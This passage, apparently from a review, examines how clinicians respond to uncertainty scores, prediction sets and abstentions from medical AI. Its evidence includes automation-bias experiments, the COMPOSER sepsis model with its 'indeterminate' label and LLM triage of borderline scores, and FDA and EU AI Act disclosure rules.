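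Different wording might help, such as "heart failure not ruled out", but this experiment tested only one message. Another study provides some evidence that a few words can matter. In Liu and Wu's *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), 96 Chinese physicians diagnosed ten written cases with advice from GPT-5.2. The four groups differed only in what the screen told them about who was responsible for the decision. Accuracy was 59% in the control group, 72% in a group whose prompts changed with the situation and drew attention to responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, and 50% in a group told that they shared responsibility equally with the developers. Each group had only 24 physicians, and the drop to 50% was not statistically significant.

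### When the software shows its confidence

Displaying a score next to the prediction keeps the information that an abstention removes. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 28 US professionals, most of them radiologists, who classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They classified ten images unaided and then ten with each of four displays: a label only, a label with probabilities, an added outline of the suspected tumour, and an outline with high- and low-confidence areas marked. The model was right 81% of the time. The researchers counted a top probability of at least 90% as high confidence.

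This table compares images that have a score with images that have only a label. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, five-point scale | −0.16 (p = 0.023) | +0.10 (p = 0.169) |
| Agreement, five-point scale | −0.19 (p = 0.005) | +0.11 (p = 0.121) |
| Accuracy, percentage points | −8.7 (p = 0.675) | −1.5 (p = 0.020) |
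| Time per image | longer (p = 0.009) | no clear change (p = 0.818) |

Trust was slightly higher with high scores, but the increase was not statistically significant, although the abstract calls it substantial. The abstract also says that high scores led to over-reliance, which reduced accuracy.

The accuracy figures are odd because the 8.7-point drop at low confidence has almost no statistical support, while the 1.5-point drop at high confidence is significant. This would require the low-confidence estimate to have a standard error more than 30 times that of the high-confidence estimate, yet the two standard errors are nearly equal in each of the other three rows. If two numbers in the accuracy row were swapped in print, the standard errors would match there too, at just under 4 points. Accuracy would then have dropped by 8.7 points with one kind of score and not clearly changed with the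 other, but we can't tell from the printed figures which was which. A loss at high confidence would be good evidence of over-reliance, whereas a loss at low confidence might only mean that those images were harder.

There is better evidence that people were more cautious at low confidence. They trusted the model less, agreed with it less and took longer. But everyone went through the displays in the same order and saw different images with each, so some of the change may have come from practice, tiredness or the images.

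In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) showed five medical experts nine microscope images of blood cells, each with the model's label and an uncertainty score. Three labels were correct with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. Even with the uncertainty scores, the experts agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses to wrong labels.

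Wang and colleagues conclude that scores alone cannot stop people from relying too much on a model. That may be true, but nobody in the study judged the images without scores, so the figure could have been 20 out of 30 without them. The figure also combines wrong labels that carried a warning with wrong labels that carried none. An expert who accepts a wrong label with low uncertainty has followed the score. Assessing the conclusion requires knowing how many of the 12 came from the high-uncertainty images, which the paper doesn't report.

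The experts then saw a visual explanation of which parts of the cell had made the model uncertain. It tended to raise their confidence in correct labels and lower it in wrong labels with high uncertainty. In four of 15 responses to wrong labels with low uncertainty, the explanation raised confidence. The experts said the highlighted features matched their own doubts, which reassured them about the wrong label.

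Trust alone is a poor measure of whether uncertainty scores help clinicians. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), nine physicians reviewed software-drawn outlines on spinal MRI scans. When the display included uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. The time saving is useful if the review was equally careful. A score that works should raise trust in good outlines and lower it in bad ones, but an average can't show whether that happened.

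### Physicians who discount the software

Clinicians can also underuse a model. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, measured this with 372 Danish primary care physicians. Each read six short cases of a suspected urinary tract infection, estimated the probability of infection, received one piece of evidence, and estimated again. About half of the physicians received a urine dipstick result, and the rest received the output of an AI tool. Both gave only a positive or negative result, and the researchers set their accuracy to be the same, so that each detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of patients without one.

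Bayes' rule says how far such evidence should move an estimate:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 for a positive result and 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3 for a negative one. A physician who starts at 50%, or odds of 1, should therefore go to 67% after a positive result and to 25% after a negative one. Applying the average reactions that Huang and colleagues estimated to the same starting point gives:

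| Starting from 50% | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
| Physicians with the dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| Physicians with the AI tool | 65% | 35% |

Physicians who saw a dipstick result gave estimates very close to the correct answer. Those who saw the AI tool's result revised their estimates only slightly more after a negative result than after a positive one, although the negative result was stronger evidence. Across all cases, the AI group revised their estimates 41% less than the dipstick group. In the AI group, 34% of physicians hardly changed their estimates in most of their cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group.

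Physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

The AI tool gave no uncertainty score, so the experiment doesn't show how physicians would use one. It does show that accurate numbers are not enough, because the physicians knew the tool's error rates and still misjudged how informative a negative result was. Huang and colleagues think the difference comes from training, since medical schools teach that a negative leukocyte dipstick helps to rule out infection, and no such rule exists for a new AI tool. If they are right, a hospital that introduces a confidence score needs to teach its staff what a score of 80% means in practice. The researchers used a plain positive or negative result because an earlier radiology experiment had found that intermediate risk scores from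 an AI system, which are the kind an uncertainty display adds, can make decisions worse.

In other cases, the physicians saw both the AI result and the dipstick. Some learned that the AI tool had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added no new information. They still reacted to it as strongly as physicians who believed the two were independent, and a positive dipstick nearly doubled their antibiotic prescribing. The same problem exists in sleep staging, because the model and the technologist look at the same brain waves. An ambiguous wave can mislead both, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

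### Prediction sets as advice

The clearest gains were among people with no medical training. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, randomly assigned 450 paid participants to one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. On each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set, a list of answers whose length varies with the model's uncertainty. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often.

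People with prediction sets were more accurate than people with three fixed answers on all three tasks, and the differences were statistically significant. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1% against 55.4%. When the researchers repeated that task with slightly longer sets, averaging 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The sets had no consistent effect on speed.

Two details make this less encouraging for clinical review. The sets helped most when they contained a single label, so the gain came mainly from cases where the model's uncertainty was low. A technologist who used sets to decide what to review would skip those cases and see only the ones with longer sets. The model alone scored 67.2% on the emotion task, well above the people using its sets, who would have done better by always choosing its top label. The model was also more accurate than the people using its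 sets on the Wikipedia task, but not on the photographs.

The participants also learned the correct answer after every question, so they could learn how far to trust the sets. Clinicians in a sleep clinic don't get this feedback, because no one tells them the true stage of an epoch.

### Trials that could settle more

A trial at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) comes closest to asking whether uncertainty information protects clinicians from a misleading model. UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* plans to recruit 100 clinicians, who will each assess eight written cases of chest pain or shortness of breath. They estimate the probability of five diagnoses from the history, see a simulated AI prediction, and estimate again. The design crosses two features:

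| | No interval | With a 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predicted probability | standard display | interval added |
| Probability updated by Bayes' rule | update added | both added |

Half of each clinician's cases come with deliberately misleading predictions. The Bayesian display directly addresses the problem Huang and colleagues found, because the software does the arithmetic that the Danish physicians got wrong. UCSF expects about an 86% chance of detecting each feature's main effect on accuracy, given the effect size it assumes.

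If the intervals around the misleading predictions are wide, the trial will test whether clinicians heed a warning. If they are narrow, it will test what happens when a model is wrong with high confidence, and the intervals could do harm. In May 2026, UCSF still listed the trial as not yet accepting participants.

Two related trials were recruiting in spring 2026. Rigshospitalet's *Does AI Make Clinicians More Appropriately Confident?* will compare ways of presenting AI support to 125 doctors, mainly from Denmark's obstetric departments, as they judge the risk of preterm birth. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* will tell physicians how accurate a chatbot is overall, then colour-code its answer to each case by confidence. It plans to enrol 50 participants.

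### How far this applies to sleep, heart and brain recordings

Of these experiments, only World of ScoreCraft used recordings that a clinician reads piece by piece, and it showed suggestions without uncertainty scores. In a similar, older study, *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) had nine sleep technicians label short stretches of EEG with an AI system that pointed out the wave patterns behind each label. Technicians with under five years' experience improved from 56.75 to 60.59 on an F1 score with a maximum of 100 (p = 0.05). This suggests that explanations help novices, but the study had very few participants and also showed no uncertainty scores.

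No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned ECG, EEG or sleep readers, or users of an hourly sepsis display, to work with or without uncertainty scores. In Kang and colleagues' study, a reviewer worked on flagged epochs, but there was no comparison group. This section therefore relies on evidence from X-rays, ultrasound and written cases, some of which applies better than the rest to clinical sequence models.

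Automation bias transfers best, because ScoreCraft found it in sleep technologists directly.

The deferral effect is harder to carry over to sleep staging. A clinician can leave heart failure undiagnosed, but a technologist has to give every epoch a stage, so they can't treat a gap in the hypnogram as a negative finding. They are probably tempted to copy the neighbouring stage, and an N1 epoch in a gap between two stretches of N2 could easily become N2. That would bias the scoring towards smoother nights with fewer awakenings. This is a guess, since neither Kang nor Holm and colleagues reported which stages their reviewers put into the gaps.

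Other events labeled on the same recordings, such as arousals, pauses in breathing, seizures and episodes of atrial fibrillation, can be absent, so a reader who sees no mark may move on. The missed diagnoses in the respiratory failure experiment are a more serious warning for these events, and also for sepsis alarms, where a blank on the screen can look just like a low risk.

The pace of the work also differs. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study each saw about four deferrals in a session of around 20 minutes. If software flags a fifth of a night, a technologist reviews 192 flagged epochs, spending a few seconds on each, and then repeats this for the next patient. With that much repetition, people might learn how informative a flag is, or they might stop noticing flags. Experiments with nine cases can't show which happens.

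## Hospital use: a sepsis model that can decline to answer

Since December 2022, emergency departments at UC San Diego Health have used COMPOSER, a sepsis model that updates each patient's risk score every hour but gives no score when the patient's data are too unlike its training data. Its developers have published its design, its results on stored records, and a comparison of death rates before and after the hospitals adopted it.

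### How COMPOSER decides whether to give a score

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, describe a model with three parts. The first prepares the measurements. Every hour the software collects 34 of them, such as heart rate, temperature and white-cell count, along with six other facts such as age. It also calculates how fast each measurement is changing. If there is no new value it keeps the last one, but gives it less weight as it gets older:

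weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α² × hours since measurement / 24)))

The network learns a separate α for each input. With α = 1, the value at the start of training, a new measurement has a weight of 1, a day-old one 0.54 and a three-day-old one 0.09. The software rescales all measurements to an average of 0, so an old reading gradually fades towards the average. The model can therefore account for the age of a reading without learning from how often staff take readings, which differs between hospitals. A small network then compresses the inputs into a list of 40 numbers.

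The second part checks whether the patient resembles earlier ones. It is a form of conformal prediction, but it doesn't produce prediction sets:

1. The developers chose two reference collections of equal size from the training data, one of septic examples and one of non-septic examples.
2. For each new hour of a patient's data, the software measures how similar the 40 numbers are to those in each collection.
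3. It works out what share of each collection is at least as unusual as the new case.
4. If that share is 5% or less for both collections, the software labels the hour "indeterminate" and gives no score.

A patient who is more unusual than 97% of the septic examples but only 80% of the non-septic ones still gets a score. The third part, another small network, turns the 40 numbers into a risk between 0 and 1, and the software raises an alarm if the risk exceeds a threshold.

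The check does not depend on how close the predicted risk is to the threshold. A patient with a borderline risk still gets a score if they resemble patients in the training data. "Indeterminate" therefore indicates model uncertainty, whereas most of the sleep scores described earlier mainly reflect data uncertainty.

The developers selected reference examples by limiting how many measurements an example could lack and how wrong the model could be about it. They tried different limits and kept those that worked best on a measure that penalises missed sepsis more than false alarms. With randomly selected examples, the check should reject at most about 5% of non-septic hours from similar patients, but in intensive care it rejected about a quarter. Many indeterminate patients may therefore be ordinary patients with few recent measurements, or patients like those who had caused false alarms before.

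### Results on stored records

The 2021 study used records of 515,720 patients (or encounters, according to the methods section, so some people may appear more than once) from intensive-care units and emergency departments at UC San Diego and Emory University in Atlanta. The developers trained COMPOSER only on UC San Diego data. Of more than 6 million hourly predictions, COMPOSER labeled as indeterminate roughly 20% of the non-septic ones and 8% of the septic ones, meaning those for the hours leading up to the onset of sepsis.

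The paper compares COMPOSER's false alarms with those of a plain neural network at Emory, and with those of a commercial model from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, at UC San Diego:

| False alarms per patient-hour | Intensive care | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Emory: plain network | 0.296 | 0.172 |
| Emory: COMPOSER | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| Reduction | 85% | 78% |
| UC San Diego: Epic's model | 0.132 | 0.050 |
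| UC San Diego: COMPOSER | 0.029 | 0.047 |
| Reduction | 78% | 6% |

Shashikumar and colleagues attribute a 77–85% reduction in false alarms to labelling unusual cases as indeterminate. Their comparison can't support that, because the plain network they compared with COMPOSER also lacked its method of weighting old measurements. If false alarms were spread evenly over non-septic hours, withholding a quarter of the scores would remove only a quarter of the false alarms. The check for unusual cases probably removed more, since the developers designed it to reject cases like earlier false alarms, but the comparison doesn't show how many more.

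The plain network's figures are also inconsistent. In Emory's intensive-care units, it raised a false alarm in 33% of non-septic hours, and about 3% of hours were septic. Even if it had caught every septic hour, no more than 9% of its alarms could have been correct, yet the paper reports 23%. The paper may use different alarm counts for different measures, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

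The small difference between COMPOSER and Epic's model in the emergency department matters more for what came later, because UC San Diego first used COMPOSER there. COMPOSER's main advantage in that department was in finding sepsis. The paper's other figures imply that Epic's model caught about half of the septic hours, compared with 80% for COMPOSER. COMPOSER's alarms also came earlier, a median of 2.1 hours before the first antibiotic order, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic's model.

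Across the six patient groups, the model withheld its score for every septic hour in a median of only 1.1% of septic patients. For the others, a withheld score could still have delayed an alarm.

### What staff should do with an indeterminate case

Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. The rejection rates imply that between 1% and 2% of the indeterminate hours at Emory were septic, compared with 0.9% of the hours COMPOSER scored as low in intensive care and 0.4% in the emergency department. An indeterminate patient in the emergency department was therefore several times as likely to be developing sepsis as one with a low score, although the risk was still small. That might justify another blood test or set of observations, but not treatment.

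The researchers suggest grouping indeterminate cases by their underlying risk score and number of missing measurements, then giving each group its own recommendation, such as ordering more laboratory tests. A hospital could also track the share of indeterminate cases each week and retrain the model if that share rises.

A model's ability to decline helps clinicians only if they know when it has declined. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues describe the hospital version of COMPOSER in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024). When a nurse opens the chart of a patient whose score is above the threshold, the nurse sees an alert with the main reasons for it. The paper describes no message for indeterminate patients. If there was none, nurses could not have distinguished patients COMPOSER had scored as low-risk from those it had not scored.

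Consumer heart monitors handle this more openly. The Apple Watch ECG app, for example, can report that a recording is inconclusive, so the wearer can make another. A hospital message such as "no score: no recent blood tests" would give a nurse a similar chance to act. But some readers might take it to mean that the condition is absent, as with Jabbour and colleagues' deferral messages.

### Deaths before and after the alerts

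Boussina and colleagues studied 6,217 adults with sepsis at UC San Diego's two emergency departments. The departments treated 5,065 of them in the 705 days before the alerts began and 1,152 in the 145 days afterwards. Both departments started using the alerts at the same time, so the study had no comparison group from the same period.

The researchers instead estimated what would have happened without COMPOSER. They fitted a statistical model to the monthly figures from before the launch, allowing for trends, season, patients' ages and illnesses, COVID-19 infections and how busy the departments were. They then projected it forward:

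| | Before | Expected afterwards without COMPOSER (95% interval) | Observed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8–13.0) | 9.5% |
| Patients who received the full recommended care | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5–51.0) | 53.4% |
| Antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% (81.3–84.4) | 84.6% |
| Transfers to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% (30.7–34.2) | 31.8% |

The reported fall in deaths, from an expected 11.4% to 9.5%, is 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). This is a 17% relative reduction and corresponds to 22 lives, with an interval of about 3 to 40.

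More than half of the 1.9 points comes from the projection. The death rate fell by only 0.8 points, and a simple comparison of the two periods gives a 95% interval from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 1.1. An adjustment is reasonable because the alerts ran from December to April and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter. But the projection was based on less than two years of monthly data, and the earlier winters in that data fell during the pandemic.

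The estimate of 22 lives saved also looks high given the number of alerts. The software issued about 235 a month, or roughly 1,100 over the period. In other tests in UC San Diego's emergency departments, 20% to 25% of COMPOSER's alarms were correct. At that rate, the alerts would have reached about 220 to 280 patients with sepsis. If those patients had the expected death rate of 11.4%, between 26 and 32 of them would have died without the alerts, so saving 22 would mean preventing most of those deaths. Treatment also changed only modestly, with about 21 more patients than expected receiving antibiotics on time.

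Several explanations could reconcile these figures. The alerts may have reached sicker patients than average, or brought antibiotics forward for patients who would have received them within the time limit anyway. Boussina and colleagues also suggest that the project may have made staff more aware of sepsis in general. Preparations began about six months before the launch and included teaching sessions for nurses. The true benefit may also lie near the bottom of the interval.

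Nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately after about 55% of alerts, and the patients in those cases received antibiotics sooner. For one typical patient, the researchers' formula estimates 7.7 hours from arrival to antibiotics after this response and 14.5 hours after "no infection suspected". This is weak evidence that the alert caused the difference, because nurses presumably called doctors for the patients who looked most clearly infected, and doctors would have treated those patients sooner anyway.

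The fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. EMS1 identifies that hospital as UC San Diego Medical Center in Hillcrest, which serves many patients with little access to care elsewhere. The study did not measure harm to people without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. Four of the researchers co-founded a company that sells decision-support software, according to UC San Diego's announcement of the study.

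### Why the result says little about abstaining

Even if COMPOSER saved all 22 lives, the study can't show whether its ability to decline to answer contributed. The hospitals introduced the risk score, the conformal check, the alert and the staff training together, and no patients were monitored by a version without the check. The paper doesn't report how many patients the software called indeterminate after the launch, or what happened to them.

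If the check helped, it was probably by keeping false alarms low enough that nurses kept reading the alerts. Each nurse saw an average of only 1.65 alerts a month and closed 5.9% of them without choosing a response. But the software also sent no alerts for patients already receiving sepsis treatment, or for 8 or 12 hours after a nurse had responded. These simple rules may have prevented more alerts than the check did.

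The hospital could easily calculate the withheld scores in the background and count how many would have triggered alerts, and how many of those patients developed sepsis. To measure the effect on patients, it could randomly assign departments or weeks to versions with and without the check. Boussina and colleagues cite a randomised trial of another sepsis algorithm in 142 intensive-care patients, so trials in this field are feasible.

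No randomised trial of COMPOSER appears to have been published, although its developers told Physician's Weekly that they planned clinical trials. Later research has used the model for other purposes. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, for example, used its scores to separate probable from possible sepsis.

Other hospitals have reported similar benefits from changing what happens after an alert. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, describes a study in which mortality fell by 18%, close to the 17% at UC San Diego, when a New Jersey hospital group connected a risk score to automatic calls for an emergency team.

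### Sending borderline cases to a language model

The next version of COMPOSER addresses the other kind of uncertainty, when a patient resembles those in its training data but has a borderline score. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) describe this version in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. It issues an alert for any score above 0.75 and sends scores between 0.5 and 0.75 to a second model. The original version used a single threshold of 0.6.

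The second model is Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model that is small by current standards. It reads the patient's notes, which COMPOSER doesn't use:

1. The software finds the five passages most relevant to a particular sign, such as fever or fluid in the lungs.
2. Mixtral answers whether the sign is present. It does this three times, and the software takes the majority answer.
3. A separate calculator uses the answers and Bayes' rule to rank 19 conditions: severe sepsis and 18 that can resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis.
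4. The software issues an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and Mixtral has found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

This required about ten calls to Mixtral a day, in two departments that together see around 270 patients daily. The researchers tested the system on stored records and then on 754 new emergency visits in May and June 2024:

| | Stored records, COMPOSER alone | Stored records, with Mixtral | New visits, COMPOSER alone | New visits, with Mixtral |
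|---|---|---|---|---|
| Septic patients found | 72.9% | 72.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Alerts that were correct | 22.6% | 52.9% | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.037 | 0.0087 | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

The system found about as many septic patients as COMPOSER alone, with roughly a quarter as many false alarms, but the counting rule favours the new system. The researchers counted a correct alert if sepsis ranked anywhere in the top five for a septic patient, but counted a false alarm only if it ranked first for a patient without sepsis. If sepsis ranked third for a patient without it, the system could send an alert that did not count as false, so nurses might see considerably more false alarms than the table shows.

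The test also included only patients with at least one score above 0.5. It therefore did not count septic patients as missed if their scores stayed below that level or if COMPOSER declined to score them throughout. The second model doesn't help with indeterminate cases, which have no score, because it is used only when a score falls between 0.5 and 0.75.

Two doctors reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Shashikumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the alerts would still have been useful. But for borderline scores, the software issues an alert only if Mixtral has found such a suspicion in the notes, so the high proportion is partly due to the design. If a doctor had already written down the suspicion, staff may have learned little from the alert.

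Still, Mixtral has information from clinical notes that the first model lacks. For example, a clinician may have noted that a patient's fast heart rate is due to alcohol withdrawal. The language models in ConMIL, the sleep-staging system, had no such extra information. Performance also depends on how the software uses the notes. When the researchers simply asked Mixtral whether borderline patients had sepsis, the system found only 34.4% of septic patients, and 35.1% of its alerts were correct.

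Nurses saw none of these alerts, because the system ran silently during the test. Its effect on treatment and deaths is therefore unknown.

### What regulators ask makers to disclose

US rules for sepsis software require makers to describe its weaknesses in general, but not to show how uncertain it is about each patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) set these rules when it authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a program that places patients in one of four risk categories. Makers of similar software must:

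- test how missing inputs and small changes in the inputs affect the output
- explain how to interpret the output, and show in a human-factors assessment that users can do so correctly
- list situations in which the software may not perform as expected, and groups of patients for whom it may perform differently
- state that nobody should use the output as the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis
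- monitor performance after the launch and tell users about it

A maker could meet the third requirement by writing in the manual that the software is less reliable when many measurements are missing. A nurse would then have to remember the warning and notice when it applied to a patient. In 2021, Shashikumar and colleagues presented COMPOSER's check as a way to apply such conditions to each case automatically. The FDA's rules allow such automatic checks but do not require them.

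In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance that covers AI devices more broadly. According to Emergo by UL, a consultancy, the agency asks makers to describe the model's inputs, outputs and limitations, and suggests presenting this information in a standard "model card". It also says the display should build trust without encouraging users to accept outputs at face value. The director of the FDA's device centre has said the agency plans to finalise the guidance, MedTech Dive reports.

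These rules don't cover every model in use. MedTech Dive noted that when the FDA authorised the ImmunoScore, hospitals were already using sepsis tools the FDA had not reviewed. Under guidance from 2022, however, software that gives a risk score should count as a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the law exempts some decision-support software if, among other conditions, a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The report describes the FDA's recent changes to its guidance on such software as somewhat deregulatory.

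A system like the one with Mixtral raises further questions because its second model is generative. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risks of such devices and monitor them after launch.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and the circumstances that may affect it. Article 14 requires makers to help the people overseeing the system stay aware of automation bias. Neither article requires an uncertainty score for each prediction.
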